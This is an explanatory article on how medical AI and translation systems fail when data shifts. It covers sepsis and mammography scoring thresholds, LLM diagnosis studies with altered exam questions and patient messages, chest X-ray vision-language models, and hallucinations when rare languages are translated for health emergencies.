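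Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The change of hospital may not explain the whole gap, because Epic had also used a different definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers imprecise. If two teams disagree about who had sepsis and when it began, the same risk scores will give them different AUROCs.

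Epic responded that a higher threshold would reduce false alarms and suit doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. With a higher threshold, the model would also have missed even more patients, and its AUROC would not have changed.

Results from other hospitals suggest that Michigan was not unusual. The meta-analysis pooled 922,754 cases and found an average AUROC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83 (good) across published tests. Some of that range may reflect differences in definitions and scoring methods rather than in patients.

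COVID-19 changed the patients while the hospitals and the sepsis model stayed the same. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case, with at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before, the model flagged 953 of 10,159 patients a day, or 9%. Three weeks after, it flagged 1,363 of 6,634, or 21%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

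Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This alone would raise the share of patients with alerts, but it does not explain why the number of alerts rose by 43%. If the only change had been that 3,525 patients without alerts stayed away, the share would have risen to about 14% and the number of alerts would not have risen. The extra alerts may have been correct, since COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, but the study did not measure accuracy. Even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis.

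Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, using a different type of model that each hospital can tune on its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the new version through 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. The study also ran the old version silently on the same patients, so easier cases cannot explain any difference between the two. The new version did better at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

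| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

For the sepsis model, an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan was equivalent to one of 37 at Emory. Michigan would have missed more patients with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's. The model performed best where more of the sepsis cases began in the emergency department. Sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay is harder to predict, so at least some of the variation in performance is probably due to harder cases rather than unfamiliar patients.

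The figures also somewhat overstate the model's performance. Epic advises against relying on its scores in the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis in that window. At Michigan, they made up 30% of sepsis cases. The study also counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, which an alert might prompt them to do. This is less of a worry because sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch. The study did not show that the new version saves lives. Across the four sites, staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours. In August 2025, Epic said that 731 hospitals used the new version and that more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

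### A software upgrade in a breast-screening clinic

*Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* explains that mammography machines differ in their detectors and that each manufacturer processes the raw image in its own way before a radiologist sees it. British screening clinics don't routinely keep the raw images, so AI systems have to work with the processed ones.

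Researchers ran Mia, a commercial breast-screening system from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 past screens from Grampian, in north-east Scotland. The screens came from five machines of the same model. Kheiron had trained Mia on images from several manufacturers, including the maker of these machines, but had not tested it on this model. Mia gives each woman a score, and those who score above its threshold should return for more tests.

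Mia ranked the women very well, with an AUROC of 0.95. But at Kheiron's preset threshold of 0.1117, it would have recalled 48.3% of them, while the clinic's radiologists recalled about 5%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* cites the 48.3% figure as a warning to buyers.

Kheiron then set a higher threshold using some of Grampian's own images. This helped, but the recall rate jumped on four of the machines, on a different date for each, when its software was upgraded. With the new threshold, the monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13% before the upgrade and between 24% and 39% after it. Mia had not changed, and the upgrade had no obvious effect on the radiologists. The solution was to use a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it.

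With these thresholds, Mia recalled 13.0% of the 45,444 women whose images were not used to set them. Compared with the preset threshold, it recalled about 16,000 fewer women but flagged 21 fewer of the 303 cancers that screening had found (277 instead of 298). Its recall rate was still more than double that of the first radiologist to read each image, who caught 261 of the cancers.

A fixed threshold can turn a modest change in scores into a large change in recalls because nearly everyone who attends screening is healthy, and many healthy women score just below the threshold. Suppose the scores, on a suitable scale, follow a bell curve with average m and standard deviation s. For a threshold t, the recall rate is:

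recall rate = 1 − Φ((t − m) / s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the threshold is 1.3 standard deviations above the average, the system recalls 9.7% of women. If an upgrade raises every score by 0.7 standard deviations, the threshold is now only 0.6 above the average, and the system recalls 27.4%. The women are still in the same order, so the AUROC is exactly what it was.

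If the scores fall by the same amount instead, only 2.3% of women are recalled. A fall is more dangerous than a rise because clinics soon complain when too many healthy women are recalled, but missed cancers may take years to appear.

Scores fell on one type of machine in Switzerland. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran iCAD's ProFound AI on 22,673 past mammograms from a screening programme with three types of machine. They chose the threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, first for all three types together and then for each type separately.

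| Machine | Share flagged at the shared threshold (23) | Cancers missed at the shared threshold | Machine's own threshold | Cancers missed at its own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 2 of 62 | 37 | 4 of 62 |
| GE | 22.7% | 2 of 20 | 30 | 2 of 20 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 12 of 33 | 16 | 8 of 33 |

The table covers cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Their median score was about 75 out of 100 on the Siemens and GE machines, but 28 on the Philips machine. A score that low might falsely reassure a radiologist used to the other machines.

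This looks like an out-of-distribution (OOD) failure. An iCAD executive told the researchers that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The gap also remained after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other differences between the women. But iCAD has not published details of its training data, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

Blum and colleagues conclude that the AI performed poorly on the Philips machine even with a threshold set for that machine, and that clinics may need to stop using AI on some machines. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for separate thresholds. The Philips threshold flagged only 8.4% of women, and a lower one would have caught more cancers but caused more false alarms. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% for Philips, not far below the 87.7% for Siemens, and 33 cancers are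 too few to be sure of a difference.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system in England's health service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the system caught more cancers than the first radiologist (a sensitivity of 54.1% against 43.7%), with slightly lower specificity. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, and found a distribution shift that meant they had to reset the threshold.

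A threshold set on local images can still be poor if the images show an unrepresentative mix of patients. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* set thresholds for three systems using only invasive cancers, or only cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. On a representative group of women, these thresholds gave false positive rates from 8.9% below to 41.8% above the expected rate.

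### Poor photographs and darker skin

A system can also reject an image of poor quality without giving a result. Beede and colleagues (2020), a team from Google, observed nurses in 11 clinics in Thailand using the company's system for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to grade. Many nurses had to take photographs in rooms they could not darken properly, unlike the rooms where specialists usually work.

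Refusing to grade a bad photograph is safer than guessing, but the clinics told patients with rejected photographs to see a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse thought the eye looked healthy. This could mean a long journey and a day off work. A study that reports accuracy only on gradable images would miss this problem. The system seems to do well on gradable images. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) later tested it on more than 7,000 patients in Thai primary care, where it caught 91% of the cases that threatened a patient's sight, compared with 85% for retina specialists.

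Dermatology systems have had more trouble with accuracy itself. In the study mentioned earlier, Daneshjou and colleagues tested three of them on 656 photographs of skin conditions with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses. Their AUROCs were 0.61 to 0.72 on the lightest skin and 0.50 to 0.57, close to chance, on the darkest. Results were poor even on light skin, so skin tone was not the only difficulty, and the set included many uncommon diseases.

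The gap between skin tones may also have causes other than unfamiliarity. Abdelqader and colleagues note that dermatologists who label training images also do worse on darker skin. Some of the images may therefore be harder to judge, and some training labels may be wrong, but difficulty alone would not explain why further training helped.

The evidence on breast screening is less clear. Health Imaging's *Age, race and density status influence AI performance on mammogram reads* reports an American study in which patients' characteristics affected the results, but the English test of Google's system found no systematic differences between demographic groups. None of the studies in the ten-year review was designed to report results by ethnicity, so such differences could go unnoticed.

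### Where breast-screening AI has held up

Other large studies are much more encouraging. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma and Ng, 2023) simulated using AI in place of one of the two radiologists who normally read each mammogram. Across 275,900 mammograms, the results were at least as good, within a set margin, at every site and with every make of machine. At one site, the recall rate fell from 9.2% to 7.8% while cancer detection stayed almost the same. Ng worked for Kheiron, the maker of Mia, and the study used past decisions rather than live ones.

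Studies of AI in live screening support the same conclusion. *Screening Mammography and Artificial Intelligence* reports that screening with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists in a Swedish study by Dembrower and colleagues. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to screening with or without AI and found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with a similar rate of false positives. In Germany's PRAIM study, which covered 463,094 women at 12 sites, radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. PRAIM was not randomised, and radiologists chose when to use the system.

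These results are compatible with the failures in Grampian and Switzerland. In all three live studies, radiologists still helped decide whom to recall, so a bad score did not automatically lead to a bad decision. The settings were also similar to those in the systems' training data. All three studies took place in organised European screening programmes that took standard views of the breast, and the German system's maker had developed it on mammograms from Germany's national programme.

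Blum and colleagues add that most evaluations of breast-screening AI have used one site and one type of machine, and so would miss the problem they found. Most of the evidence in the ten-year review comes from Europe and North America. The review also includes studies from Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Australia, but three of those four used past mammograms, so there is little evidence from live screening outside those two regions.

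## Language models asked for a diagnosis

The diagnostic tools described so far score a fixed list of conditions, but a large language model (LLM) can respond to a written description of almost any illness. Many people now ask general-purpose chatbots about their symptoms. LLMs do very well on medical examinations. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5, a current Anthropic model, answered 1,211 of 1,273 questions (95%) correctly.

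Critics argue that such scores do not show that a model is ready for patients. They say that exam questions resemble an LLM's training data but patients' messages do not, so the model is less accurate on the messages. Abinitha Gourabathina, a researcher at MIT, makes a version of this argument in MIT News, saying that developers often train and test models on exam questions but people then use them for tasks "pretty far from that". If the argument is right, many bad answers to patients are out-of-distribution (OOD) failures. But accuracy could also fall because a patient leaves out a symptom or ignores a correct answer, and those problems need different remedies.

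### Altered exam questions

Companies rarely disclose their models' training data, so the evidence that it includes exam questions is indirect. MedQA, a widely used set of questions from the American medical licensing exam, has been public for years, so recent models were probably trained on at least some of it.

*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) showed three models only the four answer options, without the questions. The models still typically picked the right option 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Something about the options, such as their style or overlapping wording, must have helped them choose. This shortcut doesn't prove that the models had memorised the questions, because an experienced exam candidate might also beat chance this way.

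*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models depend on the usual pattern of a question. The team replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", and kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. Six models were then told to reason step by step and answer both versions of each question.

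DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, OpenAI's o3-mini from 65 to 54, and Llama-3.3-70B from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 18 and 25 correct answers, though the paper's text and table don't match on how many each model lost. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which had the smallest losses, were the only models designed to work through a problem at length before answering.

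Bedi and colleagues argue that the medicine is the same in both versions, so a model that really reasoned would score the same on both. That standard may be too strict, because the altered question requires a model to reject three plausible options instead of choosing the best of four. Doctors might find this harder too, but the study did not test doctors for comparison.

Cocchieri and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 11 models and about 3,150 questions from three collections. They wrote each question in seven forms, including one with no options, where the model had to supply its own answer. These are the results for the three most reliable models, averaged over the collections:

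| Model | Usual options | No options | Right option replaced by "None of the provided options" | Right in all seven forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | 85.8% | 64.1% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 84.6% | 55.2% | 45.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.1% | 83.3% | 63.5% | 54.1% |

Removing the answer options lowered the models' scores by only four or five points, but replacing the correct option lowered them by 24 to 34. So the models could usually produce the right answer without seeing the options, but had difficulty rejecting three wrong ones. Some of the altered questions may also have had a second defensible answer, as Bedi and colleagues' clinician check suggests. The researchers also limited how long the models could reason, which may have lowered the scores.

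Rejecting every suggestion is a useful skill in medicine, since a doctor may ask a model to choose between three diseases when the patient has a fourth. But these results are weak evidence that high scores come from memorised exam text. They do not rule out memorisation, because the version without options kept the original patient description word for word. In Cocchieri and colleagues' tests, extra training on medical text did not make models more consistent.

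Models from 2026 seem less sensitive to superficial changes. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that shuffling the questions lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash by at most 2.5 points. The models had more trouble when the researchers removed something essential. With the answer removed, Opus 4.8 responded inappropriately to 16% of the questions in one set and 38% in another. With the context removed, the figures were 22% and 92%. The choice of judge affected how safe the models appeared, so the exact rates are uncertain. The paper did not repeat Bedi and colleagues' test, so it doesn't show how far the newer models have closed the gap found there.

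### The form of a patient's message

The wording of patients' messages is probably familiar to an LLM trained on text from across the web. People have described their symptoms on public forums for decades, and the training data probably includes many of these posts, with their typing errors.

Exam questions and patients' messages differ more clearly in content. *Beyond MedQA* (2025) points out that an exam question often supplies the medical history and test results directly. At a first appointment, a doctor may have neither and must decide what to ask and which tests to order. A message that leaves out the decisive symptom would be hard for anyone to answer, even if its wording were familiar.

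In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed how messages were written while trying to keep the clinical facts the same. They started with 61 cancer cases, each with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit. They made nine changes, such as adding typing errors or extra spaces, putting everything in lower case, swapping the patient's gender, or making the tone more dramatic ("colourful") or less certain. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered each version.

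Another model recorded whether each answer told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource. LLMs can give different answers to the same message, so the researchers first measured how often the advice changed when they repeated the same message. The table shows the increase over that baseline, in percentage points, for advice about managing at home.

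| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The errors in the last column are worrying because they could delay treatment. Women were also more likely than men to be wrongly told to stay at home. But overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so other changes in advice must have corrected roughly as many mistakes as were introduced. The result is therefore better evidence that the advice is inconsistent than that it got worse overall.

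It is also unclear whether unfamiliarity caused the inconsistency, because lower-case text and typing errors are common online and may have been familiar to the models. A small Llama model wrote the colourful and uncertain versions, which may not resemble what real patients write. Doctors had supplied reference answers for only some of the cases.

A second experiment by the same team supports the critics more directly. It compared the models' diagnoses with clinicians' in 1,333 cases, most of them from MedQA. Seven of the changes should not have affected the diagnosis, but they reduced accuracy by about seven points on average. Extra spaces alone reduced it by 8.7 points when the model read the case as a written description. High exam scores therefore depended partly on tidy exam text, at least for these models. Gourabathina and colleagues say that conversation makes the problem worse, but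 the average loss was 7.6 points in a conversation of several turns and 7.5 for the written description.

Models score lower still on questions from real consultations. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on 948 questions that patients had asked in 238 online consultations. GPT-5 answered 41.2% fully correctly, 47.5% partly correctly and 11.3% wrongly. The difference between 41.2% and an exam score of 96% can't simply be attributed to unfamiliar messages, because the two tests are graded differently. The exam accepts one letter as the answer, while this test used another LLM to compare a long reply with a physician's. A reply could lose marks for omitting something the physician happened to include.

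### When members of the public use a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a person consults a language model about a medical case. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

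The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and asked each to imagine being the patient in one or two scenarios. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses. Separately, the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models. They then counted how often at least one relevant condition appeared:

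| Model | In the model's answer to the full scenario | Anywhere in the chat with a participant | In the participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | below 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | below 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | below 34.5% |

People who did not use one of the three chatbots had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those who did. The groups were about equally good at choosing the right course of action, with 43% of all answers correct. When the models were given the complete, clearly written cases on their own, they averaged 56% on that question, well below scores on medical exams.

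In the table, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell by an average of 26 points between the full scenario and the chat, and by at least 34 more between the chat and the participant's answer. The model's difficulty with unfamiliar input cannot explain the second drop, because the model had already mentioned a relevant condition in those cases. Unfamiliar input could therefore account for at most 26 of the 60 or more points lost, or about 44%.

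The true share is probably much smaller, because missing information also contributed to the first loss. In 16 of the 30 chats the researchers read, the user began with only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users added more symptoms later, but the other nine, or 30% of the sample, added nothing. In the full experiment, no relevant condition came up in 31% of chats. The similarity may be a coincidence in such a small sample, but missing information was common enough to explain most of the first loss.

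The models also made their own mistakes. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Another model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the case. These examples show that the models were unreliable, but none of these messages was obviously unlike the training data.

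The models also made the participants' task harder than the table suggests. They mentioned 2.21 conditions per chat on average, of which only 34% were relevant. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, of which 39% were relevant, so they were only slightly better than the models at picking out relevant conditions. A model could help people choose better, without knowing any more medicine, by explaining which condition is most likely and why.

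Two cheaper tests, exam questions and simulated patients, did not predict the results with real users. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. In some cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. They also replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, but they had difficulty with different scenarios than people did.

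The participants were pretending to have common illnesses. Someone in pain might describe the symptoms better, or might be too frightened to do so. The experiment took place between August and October 2024, so the models it tested are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better too.

### Models that read X-rays as well as text

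Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, such as X-rays with radiologists' reports, so either the image or the text can be unfamiliar. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur, 2026) tested small vision-language models across four public collections of chest X-rays.

The researchers first tested the image part alone, training it to recognise diseases in the NIH collection (ChestXray14) and testing it on another collection, CheXpert. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.85 when it had been pretrained on everyday photographs, and 0.87 to 0.88 when it had been pretrained on unlabelled chest X-rays. Pretraining on X-rays seems to help, but the researchers had not kept the records needed to test whether the difference was larger than chance would explain. There is also no matching score on NIH images, so the results don't show how much accuracy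 was lost in moving to CheXpert.

The team then trained models on a third collection, PadChest, to match X-rays with their reports. Given an X-ray, a model ranked every report in the test pool, and the researchers checked whether the right one was in the top ten. The test pools had 15,000 entries from PadChest and 6,800 from a fourth collection, OpenI.

| Test pool | Right report in the top ten | By chance |
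|---|---|---|
| PadChest (familiar) | 0.24% to 0.26% | 0.07% |
| OpenI (new) | 0.20% to 0.22% | 0.15% |

Relative to chance, the models did worse on the new collection, OpenI, than on the familiar one, PadChest. If each entry served once as the query, they would find about 14 or 15 of the 6,800 reports on OpenI and about 36 to 39 on PadChest, compared with 10 by chance in each case. But the models also failed on more than 99% of the familiar X-rays, so distribution shift cannot be the main reason for the low scores.

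The test was also unusually strict. Several entries could have the same or equivalent text, but a model received no credit for choosing an identical report attached to a different X-ray. Two side tests add to the uncertainty. The same type of network detected consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) with an AUROC of 0.93 in one and 0.52, close to chance, in the other. According to the paper, the two tests defined the task differently. These networks are also far smaller than the commercial models that now accept images, so the study is weak evidence of how well a current chatbot would read an X-ray from an unfamiliar hospital.

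### Newer models and clinical use

Better models still have some problems with diagnosis, even on carefully written cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study in which researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested 21 LLMs in 2025. The models received 29 standard cases in stages, as information might arrive in a clinic, and often failed to handle the diagnostic process properly. The cases used standard medical language, so unfamiliar wording is unlikely to explain the failures.

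Results are more encouraging when clinicians use the models. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) summarises a Stanford and Harvard research network's review of studies from 2025. In Kenya, OpenAI and the clinic operator Penda Health used an AI system to review urgent care visits in the background, and it reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment across tens of thousands of patients. In randomised trials, physicians with access to AI made better treatment decisions than those with only the usual resources. In another study, an AI system chose the correct diagnosis in complex emergency cases more often than senior physicians.

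The Kenyan result is the most relevant to the argument about exams because it comes from real patients, not written cases. It shows that a model can be useful in an ordinary clinic despite the weaknesses found in altered-question tests. That doesn't mean patients could use the same model safely on their own. Clinicians had already examined the patients and recorded the findings, which avoided much of the problem of missing information in Bean and colleagues' chats. Clinicians also decided what to do with the model's advice.

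Newer reasoning models have also improved on realistic patient conversations that physicians graded, according to Handler. But evidence from real care is still scarce. A review of more than 500 studies of medical AI found that nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data. Few studies of chatbots that patients use directly have followed people long enough to find out whether the chatbots reduce missed diagnoses or improve health.

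## Translation of rare languages and unfamiliar subjects

A patient and a doctor who share no language may have to rely on translation software to discuss a diagnosis. The software works well between widely used languages on everyday subjects, but with a rare language or an unfamiliar subject, it can produce a fluent sentence unrelated to the original. The user often can't tell, because most people who need a translation can't read the original.

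### Why a translation can ignore its source

Multiplying a model's token probabilities, P(y_i | y_<i, x), gives the probability of a whole translation y of the source text x. Bayes' rule splits its logarithm into two parts:

log P(y | x) = log P(y) + log [P(x | y) / P(x)]

The first part measures how common the sentence y is in the target language, and the second measures how strongly the source supports y over other sentences. If a model has learned little of the source language, it scores the source as about equally compatible with every translation, so the second part is close to zero. This leaves P(y), an ordinary language model, which gives higher probability to sentences typical of its training text.

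Koehn and Knowles gave an early example in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017). They trained several German-to-English models, each on one kind of text, and gave them the sentence "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you"). The model trained on medical documents produced the reference number of a work programme for 2002. The one trained on the Koran wrote "Take heed of your own souls." In 2018, Lee and colleagues at Google showed that adding one unrelated word to a sentence could make a model produce a translation that had nothing to do with the original, so hallucination can occur in familiar languages too.

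A second cause is exposure bias. During training, a model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, but in use it predicts from its own output, including any mistakes. It wasn't trained to continue a translation that contains its own mistakes, so one error can lead to more.

Suppose a model gets 2% of words wrong as long as every earlier word is right. If a mistake did not affect later words, a 30-word sentence would contain 0.6 wrong words on average. If the model got half of the remaining words wrong after its first mistake, the average would be 4.1.

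Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested a method that trains models using their own translations. The method reduced hallucination on unfamiliar subjects, which suggests that exposure bias is part of the cause. Speech recognisers that generate text token by token can hallucinate in much the same way.

### Four kinds of wrong output

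Hallucination is only one way for a translation to fail. Most of the examples below come from Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, and involve Nigerian Fulfulde, a West African language. The omission comes from Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*

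| Failure | Meaning of the source | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | "since you have a fever" | "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." |
| Mistranslation | "fever" | "frog" |
| Omission | "it is cold and wet" | "it is cold" |
| Repetition loop | A sentence about enzymes in the heart and liver | "ko'e ko'e ko'e", and so on |

Researchers define hallucination differently, which makes rates from different studies hard to compare. Gogoulou and colleagues count any output that the source does not imply, including "it is not cold and wet", which others would call a mistranslation. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2023) treat repetition loops as one type of hallucination and divide the rest by how far they depart from the source.

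LLMs also make additions that are much harder to spot. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, describe several from their work at Language Weaver, a translation company. In one, the English source mentioned a nuclear and missile programme without naming a country, but the Dutch translation called it North Korea's programme. The addition was plausible, and the rest of the translation was right.

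### A test of readiness for a pandemic

Bansal and colleagues, at the University of Washington, tested whether commercial systems are good enough to use in a health emergency. They used 2,100 sentences in each of 36 languages from *TICO-19* (2020), a collection that companies and public bodies created early in the COVID-19 pandemic. It includes encyclopedia articles, medical papers and medical conversations.

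In May and June 2026, the researchers tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and five LLMs: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. Several are small, cheap models, and the researchers switched off reasoning in the two GPT-5.4 models, so the results don't show what the best current LLMs can do.

The researchers scored each translation against a human one. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases the two share, while chrF++ also counts shared runs of characters, so a nearly correct word gets some credit. Both run from 0 to 100. They called a system usable for a language if it scored above 30 on BLEU and above 45 on chrF++, and borderline if it passed only one threshold. The table shows the highest score any system achieved.

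| Language | From English: BLEU | From English: chrF++ | Into English: BLEU | Into English: chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish (Latin America) | 56.8 | 75.1 | 55.5 | 75.2 |
| Swahili | 36.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 68.1 |
| Hausa | 28.8 | 53.4 | 40.2 | 60.2 |
| Amharic | 13.4 | 35.8 | 38.2 | 61.1 |
| Tigrinya (Eritrea) | 6.2 | 24.9 | 27.4 | 52.6 |
| Dinka | 4.5 | 25.3 | 14.3 | 33.6 |

All nine of the global and regional languages in the test, such as Spanish and Swahili, had a usable system for translating both into and from English. Of another 19 languages that were priorities for aid organisations, 14 had a usable system for translating into English, but only Khmer and Lingala had one for translating from English, the direction needed for public health advice.

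Even those two results are doubtful. The researchers calculated BLEU for Khmer on characters instead of words, which tends to inflate the score. For Lingala, Microsoft's system scored 44 and no other scored above 16. Microsoft may have better Lingala data, or it may have trained on some of the test sentences.

The low scores for translation from English should also be interpreted with some caution, because scores in different target languages are not fully comparable. Amharic and Tigrinya, for example, usually write a consonant and its vowel as one character, so a wrong vowel makes the whole character count as wrong. But the sentences were possible to translate, since human translators had already translated them into all these languages. Lack of training text is the most likely reason for the gap between Spanish and Dinka, although the companies don't disclose enough about their data to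 confirm it.

Four people also rated a sample of translations into English from 1 to 5, with 3 as the minimum for use in a crisis. Hindi averaged 4.5 with Microsoft and 4.8 with Gemini, Lingala 3.6 with both, and Dinka 1.8 with Gemini. The ratings correlated closely with the automatic scores, and an average of 3 corresponded to about 23 on BLEU and 45 on chrF++. The BLEU threshold may therefore be too strict for translation into English. The comparison covers only seven combinations of system and language, and nobody rated translations from English.

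A translation system with a usable average score can still produce dangerous sentences. Microsoft's translations from Lingala passed both thresholds, but the raters found critical errors in 7.1% of them. If these errors were spread at random, ten sentences of medical advice would have about a 52% chance of containing at least one critical error.

The worst output came from Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. LLMs often hallucinated the entire set of medical conversations. GPT-5.4-mini turned advice on screening patients with fever into a statement that people are "lazy, foolish, and full of anger and hatred". Gemini turned a sentence about antiseptic soap into an instruction to kill people. It also turned a statement about coveralls into a claim that the World Health Organization had not approved masks against COVID-19.

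Some hallucinations kept one recognisable word. A Kanuri sentence about face masks in Panama became one about the Panama Papers and tax evasion, as the formula predicts when a model can use only the name. Many others had religious themes, possibly because scripture makes up much of the translated text available in many rare languages.

Some systems often produced no translation for these languages. Claude declined to translate 62% of the Dinka sentences into English, often explaining that it did not know the language well enough. Gemini returned nothing for 79% of the sentences it was supposed to translate into Kanuri. GPT-5.4-mini attempted all 36 languages in both directions, but its BLEU score for translation from Dinka was only 5. A refusal can be more useful to an aid worker than a translation this poor, because the worker then knows to find another translator.

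OpenAI's content filters also blocked 27% to 28% of translations from Lingala, either because they wrongly flagged harmless text or because translation had made the text offensive. A good result in one year may not hold in the next. Google's chrF++ score for translation from Somali fell from 57.5 in 2023 to 37.1 in 2025, then rose to 59.4 in 2026.

### Invented words in Irish

A system can make translation errors on unfamiliar subjects even in a language it handles fairly well. *Synthetic Fluency* (Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2025) examines invented Irish words in translations by two versions of ChatGPT, which it calls GPT-4.0 and GPT-4.0 Mini. In a pilot test, these words appeared in translations of scientific and medical texts but not of general news. The researchers then chose an article on wind energy, another on computer processors, and a talk on synthetic life.

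The larger model invented 21 Irish verbs and nouns, or 0.86 per 1,000 tokens, and the smaller one invented 52, or 2.14 per 1,000. For "windmill", the smaller model wrote "gaothmhoill", which joins the Irish word for "wind" to the word for "delay", which sounds like the English "mill". The larger model turned the Irish noun for "code" into a verb, "códálann", with a correct present-tense ending. About 71% of the larger model's invented words and 40% of the smaller model's followed Irish rules of word formation, so a reader might mistake them for real technical terms.

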